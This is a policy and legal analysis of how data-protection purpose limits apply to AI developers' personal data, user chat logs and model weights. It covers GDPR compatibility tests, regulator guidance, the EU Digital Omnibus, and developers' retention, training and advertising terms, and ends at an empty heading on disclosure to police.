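# Purpose limitation for AI developers' data, user logs and model weights

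## What is a purpose limit, and what would it apply to at an AI developer?

Purpose limitation is a principle of data-protection law. An organisation that collects information about people must state beforehand what it wants the information for, and may use it only for that purpose or a compatible one. For example, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a sofa may not pass it to a debt collector. Any later use for a different purpose is a secondary use, and most arguments about the principle are about which secondary uses to allow.

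Some people who work on AI policy want to extend purpose limitation to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies hold personal data, stored conversations with their users, and trained models. The models are general-purpose and can do many different tasks, including some their developers never foresaw, so they can be misused in many ways. A binding rule could tie the data, the conversations and the models each to stated uses. Whether it would reduce misuse, and the damage that a company's own staff can do, depends a good deal on what the rule covers and whom it binds.

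### The rule and its history

Under Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), an organisation must collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes".

The limit on later uses depends on the company first stating its purpose. The Article 29 Working Party, which then represented Europe's data-protection regulators, explained in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) that until a company has fixed its purpose, nobody can work out how much data it needs, how long to keep the data, or whether a later use departs from that purpose. CNIL, the French regulator, therefore wants a company to define the purpose as soon as a project starts. The Working Party added that a stated purpose may differ from the real one, and that regulators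 should judge compliance by the real one.

The ban on incompatible use still allows new purposes that are compatible with the original ones. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a company that had copied customer data into a second database to run tests and correct errors. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the court allowed such copying where it is compatible with the company's original purposes for collecting the data. The GDPR has its own tests for compatibility.

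Purpose limitation is much older than the GDPR. In the late 1960s governments began to put records about citizens on mainframe computers, and several set up commissions to study the consequences. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare produced *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which set out five principles of "fair information practice". One was that people must have a way to prevent information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The Council of Europe adopted a similar rule for private data banks the same year. In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued privacy guidelines that required organisations to specify their purposes no later than the moment of collection. The guidelines were not binding (OECD, *The Evolving Privacy Landscape*, 2011), but the Council of Europe's Convention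 108, which opened for signature in 1981, was. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 added the requirement that purposes be explicit, and the GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018. The United States applied the fair-information principles seriously only to government and credit reporting, and left many other businesses to the general consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *The European Union general data protection regulation*, 2019). Several of the leading AI developers are American, so the stricter European rule applies to them mainly through their European users.

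### Clearance and purpose

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot keeps losing the middle of a long conversation. An engineer at the developer, who has clearance to read stored conversations while fixing faults, opens this one and fixes the bug. The next day the same engineer looks up an acquaintance by email address and reads what that person has been asking the chatbot.

Access control uses passwords, roles and permissions to determine who may open what. It worked on both days, since the engineer's account was authorised. Only a purpose limit separates the two visits, because the engineer was cleared to do the repair, not to look up the acquaintance. But only the engineer knows the reason for each visit. The company's access records, which list which employee or program opened which data or weights and when, would show two openings by an authorised account.

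The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that something very like this happened at Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, which settled the case. In January 2018 an employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her stored recordings. The summer before, another employee had viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A co-worker reported him, and her supervisor at first replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts, which was not absurd judging by the numbers alone. The supervisor took the report further only after noticing that the man viewed only "pretty girls", a pattern that showed his purpose when no single viewing would have.

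Ring also had bad access control, so purpose was not the only problem. Until September 2017, every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open every customer's videos. An engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch footage from bedrooms. Tighter permissions would have greatly reduced the problem but not removed it, because someone has to open recordings to do the work, and that person could still use them for another purpose.

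Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had lawful access to a database of licence-plate records and searched it for a private purpose. He was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, a US anti-hacking law, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three in June 2021, as SCOTUSblog reported. *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, highlights the majority's test of whether the gates are up or down, meaning whether a person has permission to enter a part of a system, regardless of motive. On that reading, the engineer who looked up an acquaintance probably committed no offence under the Act, though the employer could still dismiss the engineer and other laws might apply.

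A company can enforce part of a purpose limit with access controls. It can let an engineer open only the conversation named in a fault report, and only until the repair is done. Some software also checks a declared purpose before it opens anything. But the drafters of privacy law did not consider security enough by itself. In 1972, some members of the HEW committee at first trusted access-control devices to prevent trouble. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, the committee recommended a legal code. The OECD guidelines and the GDPR both list the limit on use and the duty of security as separate principles.

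### Personal data, user logs and model weights

Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and a frontier developer holds two rather different kinds. Account and payment details sit in databases with a row for each customer. Staff can find, lock or delete a row, and only those who handle billing and support have much reason to look. The developer also holds the text and images it gathered to train its models, which include information about plenty of people who have never used its products. Staff can delete a page from this collection if they can find it, but removing what a trained model learned from the page is much harder, because it is mixed in with everything else the model learned. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) lists this among the practical obstacles to purpose limitation, since personal data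 could not be removed from a trained model without considerable economic and environmental cost. The paper covers profiling and recommendation systems, and a frontier model costs far more to retrain.

User logs are stored records of what users typed and what the model answered. Most of them are personal data too, but they reveal more than an account table does, and more people at the company want to read them. Engineers use them to trace faults, reviewers to catch abuse, and researchers to improve the next model. Such access tends to spread. In its case over Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the FTC alleged that thousands of employees had access to sensitive voice recordings they did not need. Each conversation is a separate record with an owner, so a company can in principle allow its use for fixing faults but not for training. The harm from a leak grows with its size, though leaking one person's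 conversations can ruin that person without affecting anyone else. A leak can't be undone, but a company that deletes its logs after thirty days limits what a leak can expose to the last thirty days.

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Weights cannot be divided by row or conversation, as data and logs can. Nor can a developer share the part that writes poetry and withhold the part that writes malicious code, because the weights have no such separate parts. But very few people need the file. Customers and most employees can use the model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. The people who train the model and install it on the servers need more access.

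Anyone who steals a complete copy of the weights has the whole model, and the developer cannot recall that copy or cancel it the way it can cancel a stolen password. The theft matters a little less as newer models overtake the stolen one, but the copy remains as capable as it was when it was taken.

Because of these differences, a purpose limit can apply to user logs every time someone opens a record, but it can apply to model weights only at the few times someone handles the file and in how people use the running model.

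### Outsiders, insiders and the company itself

A purpose limit does little directly against outsiders, meaning people with no right to be in the system at all, because they never agreed to follow it. It helps indirectly, since a company that may keep data only as long as its stated purpose requires will have less for a thief to take.

An insider is a person, or a program acting for one, with legitimate access to a company's systems. Ring's contractors in Ukraine were insiders, and so is an AI agent that works under an engineer's credentials. A hacker who steals an employee's login is an outsider, but passes the same permission checks as the employee.

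The company itself may also collect data for one purpose and later decide to use it for another, not necessarily in bad faith. The OECD observed in 2011 that as personal data becomes more valuable, it is more likely to be used in ways that neither the organisation nor the individual anticipated. Inside the company, such a change looks normal because management has approved the new use, staff are following instructions, and the access records show only authorised access.

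The FTC alleged all three in its case against Ring. Hackers got into the accounts and videos of about 55,000 US customers, using passwords that were stolen elsewhere or guessed by machine. An employee spied on women. Ring itself used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent, relying on terms in which it claimed a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development". That wording would cover almost any use, which is what happens when a company writes its stated purpose to suit itself.

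### What makes a limit binding

A limit binds a person or company that cannot lift it alone and will face consequences for breaking it. Ring's employee handbook prohibited misuse of data, and employees signed an agreement that did the same. The agreement was a contract that bound the employees, but it was up to Ring to enforce it, and according to the FTC, Ring had no technical means of noticing a breach. Neither document gave customers any power to hold Ring to these rules, and management could have quickly rewritten the handbook.

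Law is the obvious way to bind the company. Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a lack of records is itself a problem. Hoofnagle and colleagues point out that the Article 5 principles still apply after a person has consented. The maximum penalties have also grown. In 2017 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Facebook 150,000 euros, the most it could impose at the time. The GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

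Contracts can reach companies that regulators don't, because each company that shares data can require the recipient to accept limits on its use. A company subject to the GDPR must impose such limits on its service providers by contract, so even firms that have never dealt with a European regulator can be bound by them. But the parties can amend a contract, and if one side can change the terms at will, as consumer services commonly can, the contract is hardly firmer than a policy.

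Technical enforcement means building the limit into the system so that it blocks forbidden uses. If the company's own administrators can switch the mechanism off, it restrains ordinary staff but not management. The mechanism can restrain the company itself only if someone outside the company holds a key or can check that the mechanism is still running.

A court order can make a policy legally binding on a single company. Ring says it now has strong policies and controls restricting employees' access to stored videos. Its 2023 settlement also required safeguards on human review of videos. A settlement of that kind has the force of law once a judge signs it, so Ring cannot drop those safeguards just by changing its own policies.

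Purpose limits are weaker for model weights, because Article 5 was written to cover personal data. A developer's promise to use its weights only for certain purposes is at first only a policy. It becomes binding if a customer or investor gets it into a contract the developer cannot change alone, if a legislature or court imposes it, or if engineers build it into technical systems the developer does not fully control.

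## When does the GDPR allow personal data to be reused to train a model?

A company that wants to train a model on personal data it already holds must meet two requirements of the GDPR. Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limit, requires the new use to be compatible with the original one. Article 6(1) requires a legal basis, which is one of six grounds that make using personal data lawful. Consent is one of these grounds, but the most important for AI training is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent if it has a good reason and the effect on the people concerned does not outweigh that reason.

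People often confuse compatibility with having a legal basis, partly because of the GDPR's wording. According to recital 50, in the regulation's preamble, a compatible use needs no legal basis beyond the one that covered the original collection. But in *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), the French regulator, CNIL, tells companies to identify a valid legal basis and inform people even when the new use is compatible. A cautious developer will assume it needs both a compatible purpose and a valid legal basis.

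According to CNIL, a company can reuse personal data without a compatibility test if people consent to the new use or if EU or national law authorises it. It also needs no test for any purpose it told people about when it collected their data, even a secondary one such as improving an algorithm. So the test mostly applies to companies that decide to train on data after collecting it. If a developer adds training to its privacy notice today, it has to apply the test only to data it collected before the change.

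### The five factors

The EU's 1995 Directive banned incompatible uses without explaining how to recognise them. The Article 29 Working Party supplied a method in its 2013 opinion. According to SCL's *Article 29 Data Protection Working Party Opinion on Purpose Limitation*, a company has to weigh all the relevant circumstances case by case.

Legislators were drafting the GDPR at the time. The Working Party asked them to write its factors into the new law and to delete a clause that would have opened a broad exception, according to *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Purpose Limitation Principle*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. The factors did end up in the law, in Article 6(4). The Working Party had four, and the GDPR has five because it separates the nature of the data from the consequences of using them:

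1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive, such as health data or criminal records;
4. the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes.

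Article 6(4) doesn't specify how much each factor counts or what threshold a company must meet, and the company may consider other factors too. The company applies the test itself, and a regulator will usually see the result only after a complaint or an investigation, by which time the company may have finished training the model.

### Customer-support chats as training data

Suppose an AI developer sells subscriptions and answers billing questions by chat. It told customers in its privacy notice that it would use the chats to handle their requests. Three years later, it has two million chats and wants to train its next general-purpose model on them without asking the customers.

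The link between the two purposes is weak. Arguing that a better model benefits the same customers would do little to strengthen it, because that argument could connect almost any two things a company does. The link would be much stronger if the company trained a small model only to answer billing questions, since the model would provide the kind of help customers wanted when they wrote the chats.

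To assess context, CNIL asks what people could reasonably expect given their relationship with the company. Someone who contacts support about a failed payment expects staff to read the chat, and might expect a supervisor to check it for quality. A customer of an AI company may suspect that it trains on everything, but the company never told its customers so. Customers also wrote in private, so the company can't argue that they had already made the text public, as it might with a public forum post.

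Most of the chats cover routine matters such as invoices and forgotten passwords, but some contain more personal information. One customer explains that he missed a payment because he was in hospital, and another turns out to be fourteen. CNIL lists data about minors, location data and biometric data among the kinds that need more care. Article 9 of the GDPR also bans the use of sensitive data, including health data, outside a few exceptions, even if the reuse passes the compatibility test. The EU's Court of Justice has held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under that ban. The company would therefore need a good filter before it could use the chats.

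Most customers would not be affected, because the company does not plan to make decisions about them and one chat has very little effect on a large model. The risk is that the model memorises part of a chat and repeats it to a stranger. That is unlikely to happen to any given customer, but it could seriously harm the man who was in hospital, and the company could not easily remove his chat from the model afterwards.

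The company has the most control over safeguards. It can remove names and account numbers, drop every chat that mentions illness, and test whether the finished model repeats training text. It can also let customers refuse before training begins. CNIL's AI checklist (2026) includes an advance right to object at the person's own discretion, which is more generous than the GDPR's ordinary right to object.

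If the company used the raw chats, it would almost certainly fail the test. If it cleaned them thoroughly and offered an opt-out, it could argue that it passes, but the link between the old and new purposes would still be weak and regulators might well disagree. The billing model would probably pass with the same safeguards. The outcome depends heavily on how narrow the new purpose is, so a general-purpose model would have more difficulty passing.

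Many businesses rent their chat software, and the vendor may want to train on its clients' conversations. Under CNIL guidance from January 2022, as described by Mondaq (2022), the client has to run the compatibility test, case by case, before the vendor can use the data to improve its own products. Clients have little reason to allow this, since they do the work of the test and the vendor gets most of the benefit.

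The compatibility test usually doesn't apply to web scraping. CNIL applies it when a company wants to reuse data it collected for another purpose, whereas a developer that scrapes the web collects the data for the first time and can name training as its purpose from the start. If the developer downloads a published dataset, the publisher is mainly responsible for lawfulness, but the developer must check that the dataset is not manifestly unlawful, for example because it came from a leak. If the developer buys data from a broker that gathered them for other reasons, the broker has to run the test.

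Oddly, the compatibility test is therefore stricter for a company to which people knowingly gave their data than for a scraper they have never heard of. The scraper still needs a legal basis and its own stated purpose.

### How specific must a training purpose be?

A company can compare an old purpose with a new one only if both are reasonably definite. The purpose of training is easy to define when a company builds a system for a single known use, because it follows from that use. CNIL gives the example of an organisation that collects photos of trains with passengers on board to train an algorithm that measures crowding.

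The purpose of a general-purpose model is harder to specify, because the developer can't list everything people will do with it. CNIL accepts a purpose that names the type of model and its technically feasible, reasonably foreseeable capabilities. For example, it would accept the development of a large language model able to answer questions, write emails and computer code, translate, summarise and classify text. It rejects "development of a generative AI model", which names no capabilities, and "development and improvement of an AI system", which names neither a type nor capabilities. As good practice, it also suggests listing the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions excluded by design and the conditions of use.

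This requirement limits developers only modestly. It would stop a developer from quietly using voice recordings from a transcription model to build one that identifies speakers. But the language-model description that CNIL accepts would fit nearly every chatbot on the market, so it would tell the customers in the example little about what anybody will do with the model.

*Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats collecting web-scraped data, training a model and building an application on that model as three separate purposes. Each must be explicit and specific. A developer that reuses data it collected for another purpose must also assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

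The ICO put this position out to consultation in February 2024 and received 46 responses, including 14 from the creative industries, eight from trade or membership bodies and six from the research sector. It reports that 12 respondents, or 75 per cent, agreed with its overall analysis. That is 75 per cent of the 16 who filled in the survey, and the other 30 replied by email. The figure is therefore weak evidence of a consensus, and the detailed replies show plenty of disagreement.

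Developers and some law firms told the ICO that it was hard to be explicit about purpose during training because the later uses were so open-ended. Civil society groups and creative organisations replied that "developing a model" was too broad a purpose unless the developer said what the model was for. Some civil society respondents thought it impossible to define a specific purpose during training. Both sides accept that developers do not know what people will do with their models, but they disagree about whether regulators should therefore relax the requirement, as developers conclude, or find that developers are not meeting it.

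Developers and creative organisations also disagreed about reuse. Developers wanted the purpose limitation principle interpreted broadly to support innovation. Creative organisations answered that people do not expect companies to take their work, and the personal data in it, without permission or payment.

Most respondents liked the separation between training and applications because it lets a regulator check each stage. Technology trade bodies objected that the stages run in a cycle, for instance when a model keeps learning from its users. Some financial firms worried that a purpose fixed by the developer would limit what they could later do with the model. Respondents agreed more about fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Most thought it more likely to meet the standard because its purpose is clearer.

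The ICO kept its position and said it would consider adding examples of a sufficiently specific purpose to its guidance.

### Personal data inside the weights

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018. In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator, it issued an opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board's position on describing a purpose is much the same as CNIL's. It expects developers to explain the type of model, its expected functions and whatever they already know about its use, such as whether they will sell it or use it only internally.

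The opinion also bears on whether a purpose limit can cover model weights. Article 5 covers only personal data, but the EDPB concluded that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the weights and that someone may be able to extract it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person concerned, the likelihood is insignificant both that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model and that someone obtains it through queries, intentionally or not.

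Regulators have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. They should consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model, including people who were never supposed to have it, such as someone who steals the file. They may expect different tests for a model that only employees can reach than for one that anyone can download. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If a developer can't document its claim of anonymity, a regulator may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate that person's voice.

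If the weights do contain personal data, a company that stores, copies or runs them is processing personal data and needs a purpose and a legal basis. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't cover them, so its purpose limits don't apply to the weights of a developer that succeeds in preventing memorisation. This makes sense as privacy law, because the weights then contain nobody's personal data. But the limit on weights is meant to protect the people in the training data, not to stop an employee from using the model to write malware.

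The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training if it passes a three-step test. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the Board gives developing a conversational agent as an example. The use of the data must be necessary, which means that there is no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing and that the amount of data is proportionate. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest, taking into account what those people could reasonably expect. If they do override it, the company can try to change the result by adding protections beyond those the law requires. People keep their right to object.

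The developer with the support chats would easily pass the first step. It might struggle with the second, because two million chats are a tiny part of a frontier model's training data, and the company would have to explain why licensed, synthetic or anonymised text wouldn't be enough. It could reply that real conversations with confused customers are scarce and useful, which may be true.

The EDPB's opinion explicitly excludes the compatibility test in Article 6(4) from its analysis. The EDPB adds only that the provision may be relevant and that national regulators should assess whether it applies. Developers therefore have detailed European advice on whether they have a legal basis for training on old chats, but must look to national guidance, such as CNIL's, on whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the chats were collected. The opinion also covers models that a developer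 has already trained unlawfully, which is an enforcement matter.

### The research presumption

Article 5(1)(b) treats later use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, provided the company applies proper safeguards. The EDPB's Guidelines 1/2026 keep this presumption. It is attractive to AI developers because it would let them skip the compatibility test if training counts as research.

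In CNIL's view, training a model does not count as a statistical purpose. Statistical processing must aim to produce aggregate figures for their own sake, whereas a developer that uses statistical techniques to train a model aims to produce the model. Training is more likely to count as research, which CNIL reads broadly as work that produces new knowledge. CNIL presumes that some organisations, such as universities, are doing research. A private company without public research funding normally has to meet all five of CNIL's criteria: its work must be novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible by others.

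A frontier developer could plausibly claim that a large training run meets the first four criteria, but transferability is harder to claim if it keeps its methods secret. A commercial product also doesn't closely resemble CNIL's example, which is a proof of concept showing that machine learning can work well with less training data, as part of a documented approach meant for publication.

The presumption also doesn't cover reusing research data for other purposes. A company that collected a dataset for research and now wants to build a product with it must either have anonymised the data or pass the compatibility test, and it loses the special exemptions for research.

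Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by counting privately funded and commercial work as scientific research if someone could reasonably describe it as scientific. A British developer therefore has a better claim to the presumption than a French one, although a court might still doubt that a routine training run is science. The Act also lists purposes that automatically count as compatible, such as detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. The ICO held its consultation before the Act passed.

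### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show that the processing is necessary, pass the balancing test and offer an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

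The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data so that some pseudonymised data would fall outside the GDPR. This mattered more for purpose limitation than Article 88c, because the principle does not apply to data outside the definition. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

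The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate, seemed at first to agree with the critics. Its first draft, in February 2026, removed the new definitions of personal data and scientific research, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups. In April the member states came out against Article 88c itself, according to the news report *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They held that position for about six months.

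Under a draft from May, the new exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets would not have covered data from users' prompts, Agence Europe reported. A developer that could not erase sensitive data without disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, would have had to protect them against processing for any other purpose. This would have been a small purpose limit on data inside a model, though engineers might struggle to enforce it.

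On 21 October 2026 the Council adopted its negotiating position, which restored the AI provision as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The article would settle a dispute over whether developers may rely on legitimate interest, as they often do already. They would still have to meet the balancing test. Sensitive data could remain only incidentally, and developers would have to delete it when they discovered it. If deletion is technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

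The Council kept the definition of personal data as it is, but Cornelißen points out that a new Article 25a brings back part of the Commission's idea. Under it, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. Suppose the company in the example removed the names from its chats and sold the chats to another developer. The seller would still be handling personal data and need to assess compatibility before the sale. The GDPR's purpose limitation would not apply to the buyer if it truly couldn't identify anyone.

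According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Their objections were not all about privacy. The German government mainly complained that the text protected trade secrets too weakly. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia had argued earlier that a special rule for AI would break with the GDPR's principle of not regulating particular technologies.

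The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, called the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the words "in the context of AI" are broad enough to cover nearly anything, including decades-old social media posts and data about people who have never used an AI company's products. It adds that the safeguards in the article merely repeat companies' existing duties. The Commission's draft offered an unconditional right to object, whereas the Council refers to the existing right in Article 21, which noyb describes as an opt-out in specific cases.

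Schrems predicts that large technology companies could use what they have collected "with almost no limits". That probably goes too far. On Cornelißen's reading, the balancing test survives, and Article 88bis concerns the legal basis, so a company that collected data for another purpose would still have to assess whether training is compatible with it. But noyb is right that the change favours companies. Once the law names AI training as a legitimate interest, a regulator will find it harder to tell a company that individuals' interests outweigh its own. Companies that run their own compatibility tests will also be tempted to assume that the new article settles compatibility.

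The Council's position is not law. The European Parliament has to agree its own before the two can negotiate with the Commission. It had not done so by early December 2026 and expects to in February 2027. Of the two members in charge of the file, Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, has said there can be no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments, according to Stroebele Romero. Until a final text takes effect, a developer with three years of old support chats has to apply the five factors as they stand.

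## What do developers promise about user logs, and what else are the logs used for?

A company doesn't need the compatibility test for a purpose it named before it collected the data. What a developer may do with its users' conversations therefore depends mostly on the wording of its privacy notice, and the large developers word theirs broadly. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to use conversations to answer the user, improve its services, conduct research, personalise what people see, prevent fraud and misuse, and comply with the law. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists similar purposes for its Gemini assistant, including to "develop new services". That seems no more specific than the "development and improvement of an AI system" that CNIL rejects.

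Google also has to name a legal basis for using Europeans' chats. It relies on its contract with the user when it answers a question, and on legitimate interest when it trains models on the same chat.

### Consumer terms and business terms

Most developers keep consumer chats until the user deletes them or for a default period, but make exceptions for chats they want to use for other purposes. The table compares the terms for ChatGPT and Gemini with those for Claude, which come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

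| Product | Training on chats | Ordinary retention | Exceptions | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years for de-identified copies in training pipelines | Two years for flagged chats, seven for their safety scores, five for feedback | None |
| ChatGPT (consumer plans) | Unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | No fixed limit for content behind a ban, or for security and legal needs | On the Free and Go plans |
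| Gemini (personal accounts) | Unless the user opts out | 18 months by default; 72 hours with saved activity off | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read | Not based on chats, as of May 2026 |

The exceptions let developers keep some chats after users delete them. Google has people read a sample of Gemini chats to rate the answers. It disconnects each chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, which protects the user's identity. But because of this, deleting the chat from one's history doesn't delete the reviewed copy, which Google keeps for up to three years. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has de-identified and separated from the user's account, if the user allowed training.

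Businesses get much better terms than consumers. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data from its API, the interface through which other companies build its models into their software, unless a customer opts in. It keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have "zero data retention", meaning that OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic also promises not to train on business data without explicit permission. Companies have lawyers, duties of confidentiality and large contracts they can take elsewhere, while a consumer can only accept or reject the terms. As a result, a company's routine queries usually have stronger protection than a person's questions about an illness.

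### Anthropic's change of 2025

Anthropic used to promise its consumers more than it does now. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from February of that year, allowed it to train on a conversation only if its systems had flagged the chat for safety review, the user had reported it (for instance with the feedback button), or the user had explicitly opted in.

Later that year, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms and decide. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic said that training on real conversations would improve skills such as coding and reasoning, and would make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless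 chats.

Those who agreed also accepted much longer storage, up to five years instead of 30 days. The 30 days are how long Anthropic takes to clear a chat from its servers after the user deletes it, while the five years are how long it may keep a de-identified copy for training. Anthropic had previously been shortening its retention periods. Under an older statement, *Data input controls and audit*, it deleted consumer chats within 90 days and kept feedback for ten years.

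The change respected purpose limitation fairly well. Anthropic told people before it collected data for the new purpose, let them refuse and keep the product, and left old chats alone unless the user resumed them. If a user who had allowed training reopened a conversation from 2024 to ask one more question, that conversation came under the new terms, even though Anthropic had promised not to train on it by default when the user began it. There was also only one setting, so users couldn't let Anthropic use their chats to catch scammers without also letting it use them to build a better coding model.

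Anthropic describes its setting for training on chats as a choice. ConductAtlas's summary of the policy in force since July 2026 calls it an opt-out, meaning Anthropic may train on chats unless the user turns the setting off. Many people click past such screens, so the wording of the question and the default position of the switch probably matter more than the principle of user choice.

Neither answer covers a chat that Anthropic's automated systems flag as breaking its usage policy. Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety score, the software's rating of how likely the chat was to break the rules, for up to seven. The opt-out from training doesn't apply to these chats. Under the February 2025 policy, Anthropic could train on them only to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its rules, which included training models for its own trust and safety team. The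 company removed the user's ID before training, but reserved the right to reattach it to act against the person responsible. If the system wrongly flags a novelist's detailed questions about poisons, the novelist could lose both the training choice and the short retention period.

A user who agrees to let Anthropic train on their chats and later changes their mind can stop only future use. Anthropic will leave their earlier chats out of new training runs, but not out of runs already in progress, and it won't change models it has already trained. It also promises to stop using the stored copies, but it promises to delete them only if the user deletes the chats. Users who expect to change their minds can use incognito chats, which never go into training.

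In November 2026, Google began letting people keep their Gemini chat history without allowing it to train on their chats (Bonggolto, *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline*, 2026). Until then, anyone who didn't want Google to train on their chats had to turn off the setting that saved them, and so lost their history. People who allowed training may simply have wanted to keep their history, so their agreement was poor evidence of what they thought about training.

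### Advertising

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. It said that more than a billion people used Meta AI every month. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the change covered chats on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and through Meta's smart glasses. According to MacRumors (2025), people could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive topics to target advertisements, and would not use any chat from before 16 December.

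Meta left out the EU and the UK, probably because the GDPR, or Britain's version of it, applies there. The company, the assistant and the kinds of conversation are the same there as elsewhere, so the exemption is decent evidence that a binding rule changes what a developer does with its logs, at least for a while.

In the United States, the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to suspend the practice. It argued that chats reveal far more than clicks do, including people's relationships and mental health, and that an existing FTC order required Meta to assess the risks of any "new or modified" use of consumer data. The order limits purpose only indirectly, since it makes Meta examine and document the new use but doesn't forbid it.

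OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and began testing it on 9 February. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, reported a minimum commitment of $200,000 per advertiser. It also reported that OpenAI personalises advertisements using the topic of the current conversation, past chats, the assistant's memory of the user and earlier responses to advertisements. OpenAI's policy of May 2026 restricts this personalisation to the Free and Go plans, so the uses of a ChatGPT log depend partly on how much the customer pays. Users on those plans can control what data the personalisation draws on. OpenAI may also receive information from advertisers about what people buy.

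Google has promised that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show advertisements, and that it will say so clearly if this changes. In October 2026, however, it updated its general privacy policy to allow advertising based on what people share through Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its AI services draw on a user's other Google accounts. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) explains that Google doesn't use the contents of Gmail, Drive or Photos for targeted advertising by default, but that connecting them to certain other Google services could change that. Disconnecting them later may leave data that Google has already saved in the user's search history. An email can therefore move from a product with a strict rule to one with a looser rule without Google breaking a promise, for example when a user connects Gmail to get a better answer about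 a holiday booking.

Anthropic says in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that Claude remains free of advertising. This is Anthropic's own policy, which it could change with notice, as it changed its policy on training.

### Disclosure to the police

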